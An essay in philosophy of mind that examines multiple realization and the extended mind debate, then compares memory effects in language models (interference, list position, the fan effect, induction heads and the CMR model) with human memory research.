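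Shapiro knew about lateral inhibition and drew the opposite conclusion. He thought it recurs because there are only a few workable ways to build a system that sees, which would make multiple realization rarer than philosophers suppose. He could add that if lateral inhibition is what matters, crabs and mammals perform the function by the same means and his third premise applies. Weiskopf answers that the same question then arises for lateral inhibition itself, which histamine, GABA and silicon circuits all carry out. This seems enough to save multiple realization, but the eyes share Mach bands because they share a procedure as well as a purpose. If two devices both formed images but only one used lateral inhibition, we would have much less reason to expect the same illusions in both.

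### When mechanisms are different enough

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, suspect that many apparent cases of multiple realization come from careless comparison. Philosophers describe pain coarsely enough that a person and an octopus can both have it, then describe brains so finely that no two species match. In a later version of the paper, Bechtel and Mundale argue that the brains also look alike when described as coarsely as the pain, and that the pains look different when described as finely as the brains. As support, they point out that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by what they do and partly by comparison with other species, which would hardly be possible if each species had its own unrelated arrangement.

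In a discussion of *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, Kenneth Aizawa argues that finding a function in the same place in two brains doesn't show that the same mechanism carries it out. Another participant answers that scientists identify an area such as V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, by how its cells are organized as well as where it is. They disagree about how much we learn about the mechanism from finding that two animals share a brain area.

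Weiskopf doesn't think the level of detail is the real problem, because even a coarse description may distinguish several mechanisms for the same function. He asks whether there is a good reason to group things one way by function and another way by mechanism, and often there is. For example, a researcher who knows only that some cells inhibit their neighbours will list the circuits that could produce this inhibition and rule them out one by one. To do this, the researcher needs one name for the function and several for the mechanisms.

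Thomas Polger and Shapiro have tried to say exactly when the differences are large enough. In the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017), they give four conditions, which a digital and an analogue watch meet:

1. One scheme of classification puts the two things together. Both are watches, as opposed to toasters.
2. Another scheme separates them. A jeweller would repair them differently.
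3. The features that separate them are among those that qualify them for the shared category. The parts that a jeweller treats differently are the parts that keep time.
4. The difference is more than ordinary variation within the category. Two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length would fail here.

Polger and Shapiro don't count an hourglass and a watch as one function carried out by different mechanisms, because they don't think the two are similar enough to begin with. Polger also rejects a well-known example in which researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets learned to see, though less well than usual. Polger argues that the rewired area came to work just as a normal visual area does, so it isn't a second mechanism for seeing.

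Polger and Shapiro conclude that the standard examples, including those from artificial intelligence, often fall short, but they expect some psychological kinds to have several realizations and others to be identical to neural kinds. The crab and the mammal probably qualify as a real example, since their retinas differ in ways that go well beyond slight differences in how they inhibit. Applying the conditions still requires judgement about which schemes of classification to use and how much variation is ordinary.

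### Kinds as parts of good models

Weiskopf's second reply to Shapiro and Kim changes the test for being a kind. Shapiro and Kim expect a kind to support many generalizations about its members. Weiskopf proposes that a functional category is a kind if it is a useful part of many well-supported models of how creatures do things. One of his examples is the central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythm for walking, swimming or digestion. Researchers simulated a three-neuron circuit from the lobster's stomach with many combinations of connections, and more than 450,000 versions produced the right rhythm even by a fairly strict standard. In another experiment, a team replaced one living neuron in such a circuit with an electronic one and could still get the same pattern. Knowing that an animal has a pattern generator in a certain place helps explain how it swims, even if we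 don't know which version it has.

Short-term memory buffers hold information for a moment. Neurons can do this by firing in a cycle, and a computer can do it by refreshing electrical registers. Weiskopf doubts that there are many interesting truths about all short-term buffers, but he counts them as a kind because they appear in many good models of people, animals and computers.

This account describes well how scientists build models, and it makes being a kind a matter of degree. It is less useful for predicting what a newly built machine will do. If few generalizations are true of all buffers, knowing that a machine has one lets us fit it into a model but predict little else about it. Kim made a similar point about jade. Weiskopf anticipates the objection that he has changed the subject, and replies that the question of multiple realization never depended on defining kinds by laws. He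 is right, but we would still have to ask separately whether findings about one system apply to another.

### A person and a language model

Addition is a good test because Lindsey and colleagues traced part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, and the model does not carry the 1 as the woman does.

No experiment on Haiku would settle Kim's first two premises, which are about kinds and physical causes in general. His third premise needs evidence about the mechanisms, and the tracing supplies some. But findings can carry over even when mechanisms differ, as they do with pegs and eyes, so whether they carry over here has to be tested too. One can do this by checking whether psychologists' findings about people doing sums are also true of models. The evidence would have to be a shared side effect, comparable to Mach bands, that neither the teachers nor the developers were aiming at. Usually getting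 the right answer would not count, because that is part of being able to add.

Unlike crabs, which did not learn to see from mammals, the model learned from human writing. If it made the same mistakes as people, it might have learned them from text that contained them. We could then predict its mistakes from ours, but only the kinds that people write down. We would have no reason to expect it to share anything that leaves no trace in text, such as how long people take to do a sum. Researchers looking for a shared regularity would do better to choose one that the model could not have learned from its training data.

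If such tests kept failing, Kim's case for local theories would look right, and there would be one psychology of human addition and another of Haiku's. Each new model might need its own too, unless models turned out to be as alike as he thinks people's brains are.

Shapiro's argument depends first on whether the differences between the woman and Haiku affect how they add. A program that carried the 1 on silicon chips would arguably add by the same means as she does, and by his third premise the two would be one kind with one realization. So people who doubt multiple realization don't always separate machines from people. Haiku's method, as far as anyone has traced it, looks like a different means, so his second premise applies. The eyes seem to refute that premise as a general rule, so anyone using it here would have to show that the woman and Haiku share nothing of interest beyond getting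 sums right, which takes the same evidence as Kim's argument.

Polger and Shapiro's fourth condition, that the difference must go beyond ordinary variation within the kind, is the hardest to apply here. People who add 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1 presumably show only ordinary variation among adders. Anyone who claims that Haiku's method goes beyond such variation needs a reason other than its running on a chip. Its difficulty with long numbers might be such a reason if no human method of adding fails in the same way.

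## The dispute over whether a notebook can hold memories

Philosophers have argued since 1998 over whether an imaginary man's notebook holds his memories. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the museum's location in the notebook and walks there too.

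Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, since the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They reject the alternative, that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook and learns the address when he looks, as "one step too many". It would make the notebook part of the explanation of nearly everything he does, and nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a twin of Otto who is physically identical to him from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so they conclude that the two men have different beliefs although nothing inside them differs.

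The rule behind this is the parity principle. Part of the world counts as part of a cognitive process if we would readily call what it does cognitive had it happened in the head. Clark and Chalmers first apply the principle to the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including 200 to select the button, while the same turn in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers imagine a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does, and ask what would entitle us to count the implant's work as thinking but not the computer's.

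Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person can look up as a belief. Otto's notebook entries qualify because he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, can get at the information easily, and accepts what he reads without question. He also wrote the information down because he had consciously accepted it, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that they can't comfortably drop this condition or keep it. If they drop it, anyone with a telephone and a directory service already believes the number of every person listed. But keeping it means that a conscious act inside Otto's head determines what he believes, which makes the notebook look more like a tool than a part of his mind.

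Drayson (2010), in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, takes the conditions to describe standing beliefs like Inga's rather than cognition in general. This reading answers the objection that imagining is surely cognitive, even though we don't automatically accept what we imagine. It doesn't answer Rupert's telephone directory objection, because that objection is about beliefs.

### The argument from kinds

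An opponent could refuse to call the entry in the notebook a belief because people don't use the word that way. Clark and Chalmers reply that they are recommending a use of the word. They argue that a wider notion of belief, one that covers Otto, would be "more akin to a natural kind" because it would be more unified and explain more. They are no longer relying on our reaction to Otto's story, since whether a category explains more is partly a question for science.

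In *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, Rupert (2013) reconstructs the argument in this way:

1. If the most powerful known framework for explaining some subject presupposes certain kinds of state, we should at least tentatively accept that states of those kinds exist.
2. The most powerful known framework for explaining intelligent behaviour presupposes kinds that have a significant number of instances outside the human organism.
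3. So we should at least tentatively accept that human cognition extends beyond the organism.

Rupert uses "natural kinds" to mean only the kinds that successful sciences use or look for, so the argument doesn't depend on essences or on Boyd's clusters. He attacks the second premise, with memory as his test case, partly because cognitive scientists have long studied memory but rarely work with beliefs as broadly described as Otto's.

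Rupert prefers the view that Otto's thinking depends heavily on the notebook but goes on inside Otto. Philosophers call this embedded cognition, as opposed to extended cognition. Both views can explain how Otto gets to 53rd Street. Rupert thinks that if they explain it equally well, we should choose the embedded view because it requires fewer changes to what we already accept. Clark replies in *Curing Cognitive Hiccups* that this more conservative view threatens to obscure much of what is valuable in such cases. But they agree that extended cognition must be justified by what it explains.

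### What happens when the memory is on paper

Rupert compares the notebook with psychologists' findings about memory in the head. In one type of experiment, people memorize pairs of names, such as husbands and wives, until they reach a set standard (the A-B list). The experimenters then announce that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and ask the same people to learn an A-C list, which pairs each man with a different woman. They learn it significantly more slowly than the first list, and more slowly than they would learn a list of entirely new names. Having learned that John is married to Sally makes it harder to learn that he is now married to Mary, an effect psychologists call negative transfer.

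If someone writes both lists in a notebook, Rupert sees no reason why the first list should make her slower or less accurate in writing down the second. Asked about John, she looks at the second list and reads out "Mary". She gets everything right the first time, so she doesn't improve gradually with practice as people do when they memorize pairs. She could lose the notebook, but we have no reason to think that people lose written lists at the same rate as they forget memorized ones.

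Rupert also cites an effect that shows memory working well, because a defender of extended memory might call negative transfer a malfunction and say that the line between the person and the notebook matters only when something goes wrong. In 1969 Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower gave one group of people sentences that connected pairs of words, such as "The cow chased the ball", and had another group make up their own. When the experimenters later gave them the first word of each pair and asked for the second, the people who had made up their own sentences did significantly better, a result known as the generation effect.

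Rupert imagines two versions of this experiment with notebooks. In one, the experimenter writes all the sentences into people's notebooks, including those that people made up. If everyone can consult their notebook during the test, both groups should do about equally well, because they only have to read out the answer. In the other version, people do the writing themselves. Rupert still sees no reason why having made up a sentence should help anyone find the right page. It might help if the notebook were a mess, but its owner could remove that advantage by putting all the pairs on one page. If the experimenter took the notebooks away before the test, the generation effect would probably return, but it would come from the memory in people's heads.

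These predictions are plausible even without running the experiments. A notebook could show some interference, for example if its owner wrote both lists on one page without headings and read out "Sally" by mistake. But she could prevent this by adding headings. Rupert argues more generally that such effects are unavoidable when we rely on the memory in our heads, but optional, and even hard to produce, when we rely on paper.

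He also considers conversation, because Mark Rowlands had argued that working memory, which holds and manipulates information during a task, lies largely in external stores. To follow a long conversation, we have to keep track of what both people have said. Someone who did this on paper, checking her notes before each reply, would take so long to answer that the other person would soon give up on the conversation.

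Clark and Chalmers called the differences between Otto and Inga striking but superficial. They are superficial to someone who only wants to know why Otto walked to 53rd Street. But a psychologist who studies how fast people learn or what makes them forget couldn't extend findings about Inga to Otto and his notebook, so for that purpose "memory" in the wide sense is no more projectible than "jade".

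### Memory in a broader sense

Defenders of extended memory can reply that they never claimed so close a match. Psychologists already group skills, facts and personal experiences together as memory, despite their differences, so defenders can argue that notebooks belong there too. On this view, people remember something if they have some sort of access to the information. Rupert calls this generic memory, meaning a kind described so broadly that instances with very different details fall under it.

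Rupert therefore poses a dilemma. Notebooks don't have memory if we describe it in the detail that interests psychologists, but if we describe it broadly enough to include notebooks, the category explains too little to count as a scientific kind. He complains that several critics missed half of this dilemma and took him to be saying that an external memory must resemble a human one in every detail.

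To show how little generic memory explains, Rupert imagines a man who lives in a library. He has access to everything in its books, so in the generic sense he remembers all of it. That might explain why he can answer questions that other people can't, but most people can find the answer to a hard question with enough time and motivation. They differ in how they get the information. Going to the shelves is a very different process from closing your eyes and remembering, so explaining what the man does would require specifying which one he used.

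Rupert's view of human memory seems to have changed between the two papers. In 2004 he answered the point about multiple memory systems partly by saying that human memory systems have a lot in common. For example, much of the data on learning and forgetting fits the same family of mathematical curves, power functions, and he saw little reason to expect this of notebooks. By 2013 he thought that human memory systems probably differ from one another as much as they differ from systems unrelated to memory. Human memory systems all involve changes in the strength of associations, but so do perception and brain damage. He concluded that memory is probably not a natural kind even in people.

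This makes the exclusion of Otto's notebook less damaging to Clark and Chalmers, because Inga's brain doesn't have memory either if memory must be a single natural kind. Rupert can still say that her brain has particular kinds of memory that the notebook lacks. But anyone who uses his conclusion to deny that a machine remembers should be prepared to say something similar about people.

### Whether human memory sets the standard

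The comparison with Inga treats her as a benchmark. A benchmarked kind is defined by an agreed case, usually a human one, and includes whatever is relevantly similar to it. Wheeler (2010, *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*) objects to using the details of human memory as the standard. He thinks we should first work out what makes something cognitive without mentioning where it is, and then see whether brains, bodies or notebooks qualify. He compares this to equality before the law, where the law should determine how each citizen is treated, and neither citizen's treatment sets the standard for the other.

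This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every difference from human memory counts against the notebook. But the comparison works only if there is a law, and the parity principle doesn't supply one. As Rupert points out, without a benchmark the principle implies only that whatever plays the cognitive role is cognitive, wherever it is, and doesn't specify what that role is.

Clark also prefers not to use a benchmark, and takes broadly described causal roles from common sense. Rupert suspects that this still relies on the human case. There are infinitely many broad causal roles, most of which nobody would call mental, and we presumably pick out a few because we know them from our own minds.

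For the missing standard, Rupert proposes that cognition is the activity of a lasting architecture, a fairly stable set of mechanisms that work together in various combinations to produce many forms of intelligent behaviour. He says that models of cognition nearly always distinguish such an architecture from causes that come and go. He thinks that in most people, most of the time, this architecture is inside the body. He grants that Otto's notebook could be described as part of Otto's architecture, but replies that Otto is fictional and so gives us no reason to revise the science of actual people.

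### Bell Labs and the Martians

Wheeler also argues more directly for generic memory. In *A Tale of Two Dilemmas* (2015), he restates his earlier case of an unusual person who stores and retrieves information entirely with her brain but doesn't show the generation effect. Psychologists would surely not conclude that she has no memory. The effect would then be an accidental feature of human memory, and its absence couldn't disqualify a notebook.

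Rupert isn't sure that psychologists would react this way, but he thinks it wouldn't matter if they did. It can be useful to talk about "Bell Labs research", meaning everything that came out of one company's laboratories, without supposing that the transistor has anything deep in common with the laboratories' other products. "Memory" might be a useful label of the same sort. He notes that hundreds of cognitive scientists attended a memory conference in York in 2011 and that, as far as he could tell, nobody there reported research on memory in general.

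Wheeler's case shows that the generation effect isn't necessary for memory, but the woman in it lacks only that one feature. For all we know, she forgets at the usual rate and has trouble learning who John's new wife is, so most findings about other people's memory would still apply to her. A notebook lacks nearly all the features that psychologists have found in human memory.

Rupert uses the tweak-and-extend test, which is based on how scientists extend their models, to distinguish a real generic kind from a convenient label. Scientists start with a model that explains one phenomenon well, then try to explain related ones by adding a term or changing the value of a parameter. If this works, the phenomena belong to one kind, because their causes have overlapping parts that are related in similar ways. Otherwise they belong to different kinds, even if grouping them together seemed natural.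 The woman without the generation effect would probably pass, since psychologists could keep most of their model of memory and change only the part that produces the effect. The eyes of horseshoe crabs and mammals would probably pass too, at least for the illusory stripes that both produce, because both models would include lateral inhibition.

Rupert applies the test to Martians who behave as we do when we remember things, but through very different mechanisms. If no adjustment to a model of human memory would explain their behaviour, he concludes that they don't remember, as long as "memory" is supposed to name a natural kind. He knows this sounds wrong to many people. He thinks we are inclined to say the Martians remember because they behave like us and the word would be handy, and that neither reason bears on how scientists explain human behaviour. He also finds it incredibly implausible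 that such different mechanisms would produce the same behaviour in every respect memory researchers care about. Mark Sprevak has used similar Martians to argue that any functionalism broad enough to include them would extend the mind absurdly far.

Wheeler objects that the test assumes more than Rupert's original definition of a natural kind, which required only usefulness in science. The objection is fair, because a category could support good predictions even if its members had no working parts in common. Wheeler's earlier paper gives a possible example from biology. Vertebrates and fruit flies both have enzymes that break down alcohols, but the two enzymes have unrelated structures and use different chemical reactions. A model of one reaction could hardly be adjusted to fit the other, yet knowing that an animal has such an enzyme helps predict how it copes with alcohol. Rupert could answer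 that this prediction follows from the enzyme's function, but that few others do. It is also unclear how much adjustment he would allow, since with enough changes any model can become any other.

### Reasoning with written symbols

Wheeler then argues that defenders of extended cognition can accept either side of Rupert's dilemma. He relies on an idea from artificial intelligence, the physical symbol system, which is roughly a physical system that automatically combines and rearranges symbols according to their structure, as a program does when it derives one formula from another. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon claimed that such a system, suitably organized, has what is necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. Wheeler needs only the weaker claim that such a system is sufficient for some advanced abilities, such as mathematics and logic.

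Wheeler combines this with William Bechtel's account of how people might do mathematics and logic. According to Bechtel, the brain works like a neural network that is good at recognizing patterns, and some of the symbols are outside it, such as on paper. The network learns to respond to the symbols' structure as the person looks at them and manipulates them. Wheeler suggests that the network and the written symbols form one physical symbol system that extends outside the body. Psychologists who study reasoning care about the details of such systems, so this would be a finely described kind with external instances. The systems for logic, mathematics and language would also share rules and symbol structures, so they would form a broader kind that passes Rupert's test for family resemblance.

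This seems to be the best of the replies, because it offers a particular kind from a research programme and doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to a Martian. It shows that Rupert can't establish his general conclusion from memory alone, but it doesn't yet establish the opposite. Wheeler notes that Bechtel seems to place the cognitive part of the process inside the skin. Bechtel's account works just as well on that reading, so Rupert's preference for the more conservative view still applies. Wheeler also admits that he would need to say more to show that a network and a page of symbols form a single symbol system. Even if they do, his examples are about reasoning, and a notebook that stores an address until Otto reads it doesn't derive anything. The examples therefore wouldn't show that Otto remembers where the museum is.

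### From Otto to an AI system

The dispute is about human cognition. Rupert assumes that extended cognition is possible and asks only whether a significant amount of actual human cognition is extended. His fellow critics Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa write in *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition* that its mere possibility isn't the radical claim in dispute. When Clark invented Metamorpho, a creature that assembles and dismantles parts of itself while solving problems, Rupert answered that whether it thinks would depend on details nobody had supplied, and that the answer might well have no bearing on people. Deciding whether Otto's notebook holds memories therefore doesn't settle whether a language model remembers, and some of the arguments apply to models much better than others do.

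The parity principle contributes little here. It rules out denying that something is cognitive because of where it is, which would be relevant if someone dismissed the model merely for not being inside a skull. But people who doubt that a model remembers are usually worried about how it works.

The first premise of the natural-kinds argument applies to any subject, including AI. The second would have to say that our best explanations of intelligent behaviour presuppose kinds that have instances in AI systems. Notebooks are no evidence for or against that. Entries in a notebook don't affect one another, whereas a neural network stores many things in the same weights, so new training can alter what it learned earlier. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether models show anything like negative transfer or the generation effect.

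Rupert's appeal to conservatism doesn't apply to a model that works by itself. Otto could remember some things without the notebook, or at least was clearly a thinker, so we could describe the notebook as his tool. When a model answers a question from information in its weights, there may be no separate thinker using them. Even if we call the weights a tool, we still have to decide whether the model remembers or does something different.

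A product that gives the model an outside store of notes is closer to Otto's case. Rupert wrote in 2004 that the intelligence of AI systems lay largely in their flexibility as self-contained units, and that putting more of the environment into them would only make them less flexible. That fits a model on its own better than one with a store of notes. His later proposal about lasting architecture would presumably include the weights and exclude most of what passes through the context window. The store is harder to place because it lasts but may contribute to only a few of the things the product does.

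The dilemma and the tweak-and-extend test apply to language models with little change, because the Martian example was already about separate systems rather than a person's notebook. If we say that a language model has memory because it stores and retrieves information, we attribute only generic memory to it, and we still need to show that this explains something about the model. Rupert advised waiting until we find some Martians and then seeing whether our models of human memory can be adjusted to fit them. In 2013 Rupert thought that we had no access to any other kind of cognition, if there was one, but researchers can now give language models the same lists of names that they give to people.

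## Comparing memory in language models with human memory

A language model can store a list of names in its weights, in its context window or in external storage. People call all three "memory", but they work differently, so a finding about one may not be true of the others.

### Three places to keep a list

Training usually spreads a fact across many weights that also hold parts of other facts. The model retrieves the fact as it processes new text through its layers, with no separate search. Later training can overwrite the fact, but it doesn't fade from disuse.

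A language model can use text in its context window without being trained on it. The model computes a "key" and a "value" for each token. Attention then compares a "query" from the current token with the earlier keys and brings in mostly the values whose keys match best. The model loses the information when the session ends or the text no longer fits in the window. Until then, the information does not decay with time, whereas people's recall drops sharply within the first minute (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025, *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*).

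An external store holds text that the model or the surrounding software has saved. Some stores return the entry saved under an exact label. Others convert entries and queries into vectors and return the entries closest to the query. The model then reads the results in its context. Someone can delete or overwrite an entry, and the model can't use a stored entry if the search misses it.

Most of the experiments below put the list in the context, so they say little about the weights.

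### Interference from earlier items

For simple lists, the context works much like Otto's notebook. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. The models were close to perfect on the other tasks too, presumably because they could copy the material from their context.

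But Rupert also predicted that a notebook would not suffer from interference, and a model's context does suffer from it. In proactive interference, older information makes newer information harder to recall, as the first marriages did in the experiment with the remarried couples. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapted this experiment for models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion weights. Each model read a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools". Every category received between 3 and 400 values, interspersed with updates to the others, and the model had to report the last value of each.

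Accuracy fell by a roughly equal amount each time the number of updates doubled. At 400 updates, all but one of the medium-sized models got almost nothing right, though the largest still did fairly well. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the right category, and at high loads the models also gave values that had never appeared. The length of the text can't explain the drop in accuracy, because with the length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right when tracking two categories but right less than 5% of the time when tracking all 46.

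Wang and Sun took their human comparison from earlier studies, in which outdated items hurt people's recall at first but additional ones eventually did little more harm, apparently because people detach old values from working memory before storing new ones. People can also forget on instruction. When Wang and Sun told models to forget all the earlier values of a category, accuracy rose by less than ten percentage points, and errors clustered on the values just before the instruction. Accuracy improved much more when they inserted a fake exchange in which the model seemed to have already answered a question about the earlier values.

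Surely nobody could keep track of 46 categories at once without writing anything down, so the contrast with people is less clear than it looks. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The problem hardly appears when there is little to track. Even the small models that Wang and colleagues tested could keep track of a few people who kept moving to different cities.

Newer information can also interfere with older information. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compares the two directions of interference in 39 models by asking for either the first value or the latest one. The models' scores for retaining the first value ranged from 113.6 to 186.4, out of a maximum of about 188. They tended to retain the first value better than the latest, whereas people tested soon after learning usually show the reverse. Interference therefore occurs in both people and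 models, but a psychologist who used human results to predict its direction in models would probably be wrong.

### First and last items

People remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. In *The Interference Gap* (2026), participants recalled 78.3% of items in position 1, 52.1% in position 10 and 84.7% in position 20. GPT-J, an early open model, showed a similar pattern with a list of 20 facts in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023).

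Cao and colleagues found no such curve in GPT-4.1, which recognized every word at every position in their 12-word lists. GPT-4.1 may still have the tendency, because a perfect score would hide it. People's curve is also flatter when they only have to recognize words.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used a more sensitive method. They repeated a token in a prompt, shuffled the material between the repetitions hundreds of times and averaged the model's predictions to isolate the effect of position. All seven models they tested tended to predict whatever had followed the token earlier. How much this tendency depended on position in the list varied between models, so there is no single language-model curve to compare with the human one.

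*The Interference Gap* also tests two searchable stores, neither of which favoured the end of the list as people did. DPR, which finds entries by comparing vectors, did best with early items, scoring 89.2% in position 1 and 68.3% in position 20. HippoRAG, whose design borrows from a theory of the hippocampus, was more balanced, scoring 86.4% and 78.1%.

### The fan effect

Someone who has learned that the doctor is in the park and that the doctor is in the bank takes longer to recognize either fact than if they had learned only one. Psychologists call this the fan effect, and the doctor's "fan" is the number of facts learned about the doctor. People are also slower to reject a false statement about someone with a high fan.

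Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, gave 26 such facts to two models, Mistral and SOLAR, and measured the probability each assigned to the words "present" and "absent". For facts not on the list, both models were less confident of the fact's absence if the person had a high fan. For facts on the list, fan made no significant difference. In a related test with lists of birds and other everyday categories, four more models showed no significant effect. These results match only part of the human pattern, and probabilities may not correspond to response times.

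Cao and colleagues have better evidence. They gave GPT-4.1 pairs of invented names for objects and locations, then tested it on the real pairs and on false ones recombined from the same names. As the fan increased from 1 to 20, the share of false pairs the model accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%, but it recognized at least 97% of the real pairs at both ends of the range. In a 1983 human study, false acceptances rose from 9% to 22% as the fan went from 1 to 4, and recognition of real facts didn't consistently decline. In a 1977 human study, false acceptances also rose, and recognition of real facts fell from 98% to 90%.

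These errors help to choose between theories of human memory. In ACT-R, a theory that the fan effect helped to shape, all the facts about the doctor share a limited strength, so each real fact should become harder to recognize as the fan grows. GPT-4.1 didn't show this pattern. In global-matching theories, an item's familiarity depends on the sum of its matches to everything studied. A false pair made of often-used names would then seem familiar, while real pairs would stay easy to recognize. GPT-4.1 showed this pattern, although Cao and colleagues have not yet fitted either theory to the details of its answers. If the fit is good, one theory of human recognition will have passed Rupert's tweak-and-extend test, at least for this effect.

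### The generation effect

Neither the seven effects that Cao and colleagues tested nor Wang and colleagues' ten tasks cover people's better memory for sentences they made up themselves.

People tend to remember a sentence better if they made it up than if they read it, presumably because the work of making it up leaves something behind that reading doesn't. A language model probably can't show this effect in the same way for text in its context, because its later computations depend on the tokens there and not on how they got there. If a model makes up a sentence and an experimenter gives exactly the same text to a fresh copy, both copies should do equally well on a memory test. A model might still do better with sentences in its own style, but it would do just as well if someone else had supplied them. This argument doesn't apply to memory in the weights, because training a model on its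 own sentences might well have different effects from training it on other people's.

### Induction heads and human recall

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which draw information from earlier text in different ways. Induction heads find an earlier sequence and continue it. If the context contains "A B" and then another A, they make the model more likely to predict B next. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a two-step process. First, a head in an early layer copies information about each token to the token after it, so the vector for B includes a record of A. Then, when A appears again, a head in a later layer finds the token that carries this record, which is B, and copies it into the prediction. In another version, the early head finds the previous A and passes on its position, and the later head looks up the token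 after it.

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compare the version that uses positions with a leading model of how people recall lists, the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR. People who can recall a list in any order tend to follow one word with another that was near it, and more often with one that came after it than one that came before. CMR explains this by a mental context that drifts as the list goes on:

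$$\mathbf{t}_i = \rho\,\mathbf{t}_{i-1} + \beta\,\mathbf{t}_i^{\mathrm{IN}}$$

Here $\mathbf{t}_i$ is the context after word $i$, and $\mathbf{t}_i^{\mathrm{IN}}$ is what that word adds. The number $\beta$ sets how far each word moves the context, and $\rho$ keeps the length of the context vector constant. Each word becomes linked to the context in which it appeared. Recalling a word brings back that context, which helps recall the word's neighbours because their contexts were similar. The neighbours that came after the word are more likely to be recalled than those before it, because their context already included the word. CMR can recall the list strictly in order when $\beta$ is 1, but at around 0.7 it jumps around the list as people do.

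CMR and the induction head both use two look-ups. CMR goes from a word to its old context and from that context to another word, and the induction head goes from a token to its old position and from that position to the next token. CMR's store of links even works like a simplified attention head. If $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the vector for word $i$, then presenting word $k$ retrieves

$$\sum_{i<k} (\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{f}_k)\,\mathbf{t}_{i-1}$$

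The retrieved context is a mixture of old contexts, each weighted by how closely its word resembles the current word. Attention mixes values in the same way, weighting each by how closely its key matches the current query, with an extra step that sharpens the weighting.

Ji-An and colleagues then adjusted CMR's parameters to fit the attention patterns in 12 models. For groups of the strongest induction heads, the average error was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with about 1 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The best-fitting values of $\beta$ were in a similar range to those for people. Removing the 10% of heads that best matched CMR made most of the models worse at using context than removing the same number at random.

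### A successful extension or similar curves

This result comes closer than any other in these studies to fully passing Rupert's test. Ji-An and colleagues took a successful model of human recall, changed a few parameters and got a good description of a working part of a language model. The match includes the steps of the process as well as the shape of a curve.

But the corresponding steps use different representations. CMR's context is a running state that changes with each word, whereas an induction head can use a ready-made code for each position. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that deeper models may build up something more like CMR's context, but they haven't shown this, and they say it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger models. They also acknowledge that the heads they removed might matter for reasons unrelated to their similarity to human memory.

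The fits also compare where one part of a model attends with which word a person says next. A whole model's output may be less like human recall. Bajaj and colleagues found that models strongly favour the token that came right after the repeated one, which is closer to reciting a list than to recalling it freely. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) examines whether the effect in models with billions of parameters is limited to this forward step. If it is, CMR could still describe it, but only at the setting that produces recitation, which is not how people recall lists when they can choose the order.

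Three of the seven models that Bajaj and colleagues tested were state-space or recurrent models, which carry a running summary forward from token to token, rather like CMR's drifting context. These three continued earlier sequences too, so we can't infer the mechanism from the behaviour alone.

Wang and colleagues tried to make language models remember more like people. They let the models answer only from a store of four short notes, because people's working memory holds about four chunks. This brought the models' scores closer to people's, but often not their mistakes. When people recalling a list of digits got one wrong, they got the next one wrong 71.2% of the time. Models with the four notes did so 94.1% of the time, often because they left off the end of the list. Models that had no notes and were only reminded that people's memory is limited did so 56.1% of the time.

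A curve can also mislead in the other direction. *The Interference Gap* reports that HippoRAG's plotted results look closer to people's for list position than for the fan effect. Yet the fitted parameter behind the fan effect is almost the same for HippoRAG and people (a difference of 0.03), while the parameter for the balance between early and late items differs much more (0.54).

### Shared mechanism or human text

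A model might show a human memory effect because it remembers by a similar mechanism, or because it learned the pattern from text that people wrote. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* favours the second explanation because the architecture alone doesn't produce the effects. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) likewise traces how effects of position and nearness develop as GPT-2 models train on ordinary text. Neither finding rules out a shared mechanism, since training could build one.

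An effect could also come from the task. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), models trained on a task requiring the most recent items came to favour the end of the list. When GPT-2 models trained on both that task and one that required recalling whole lists, they came to favour both ends, as people do. The mixture of demands produced this curve without the models having to imitate human mistakes. People face a similar mixture, so the curve could arise for the same reason in people and models, but through different mechanisms.

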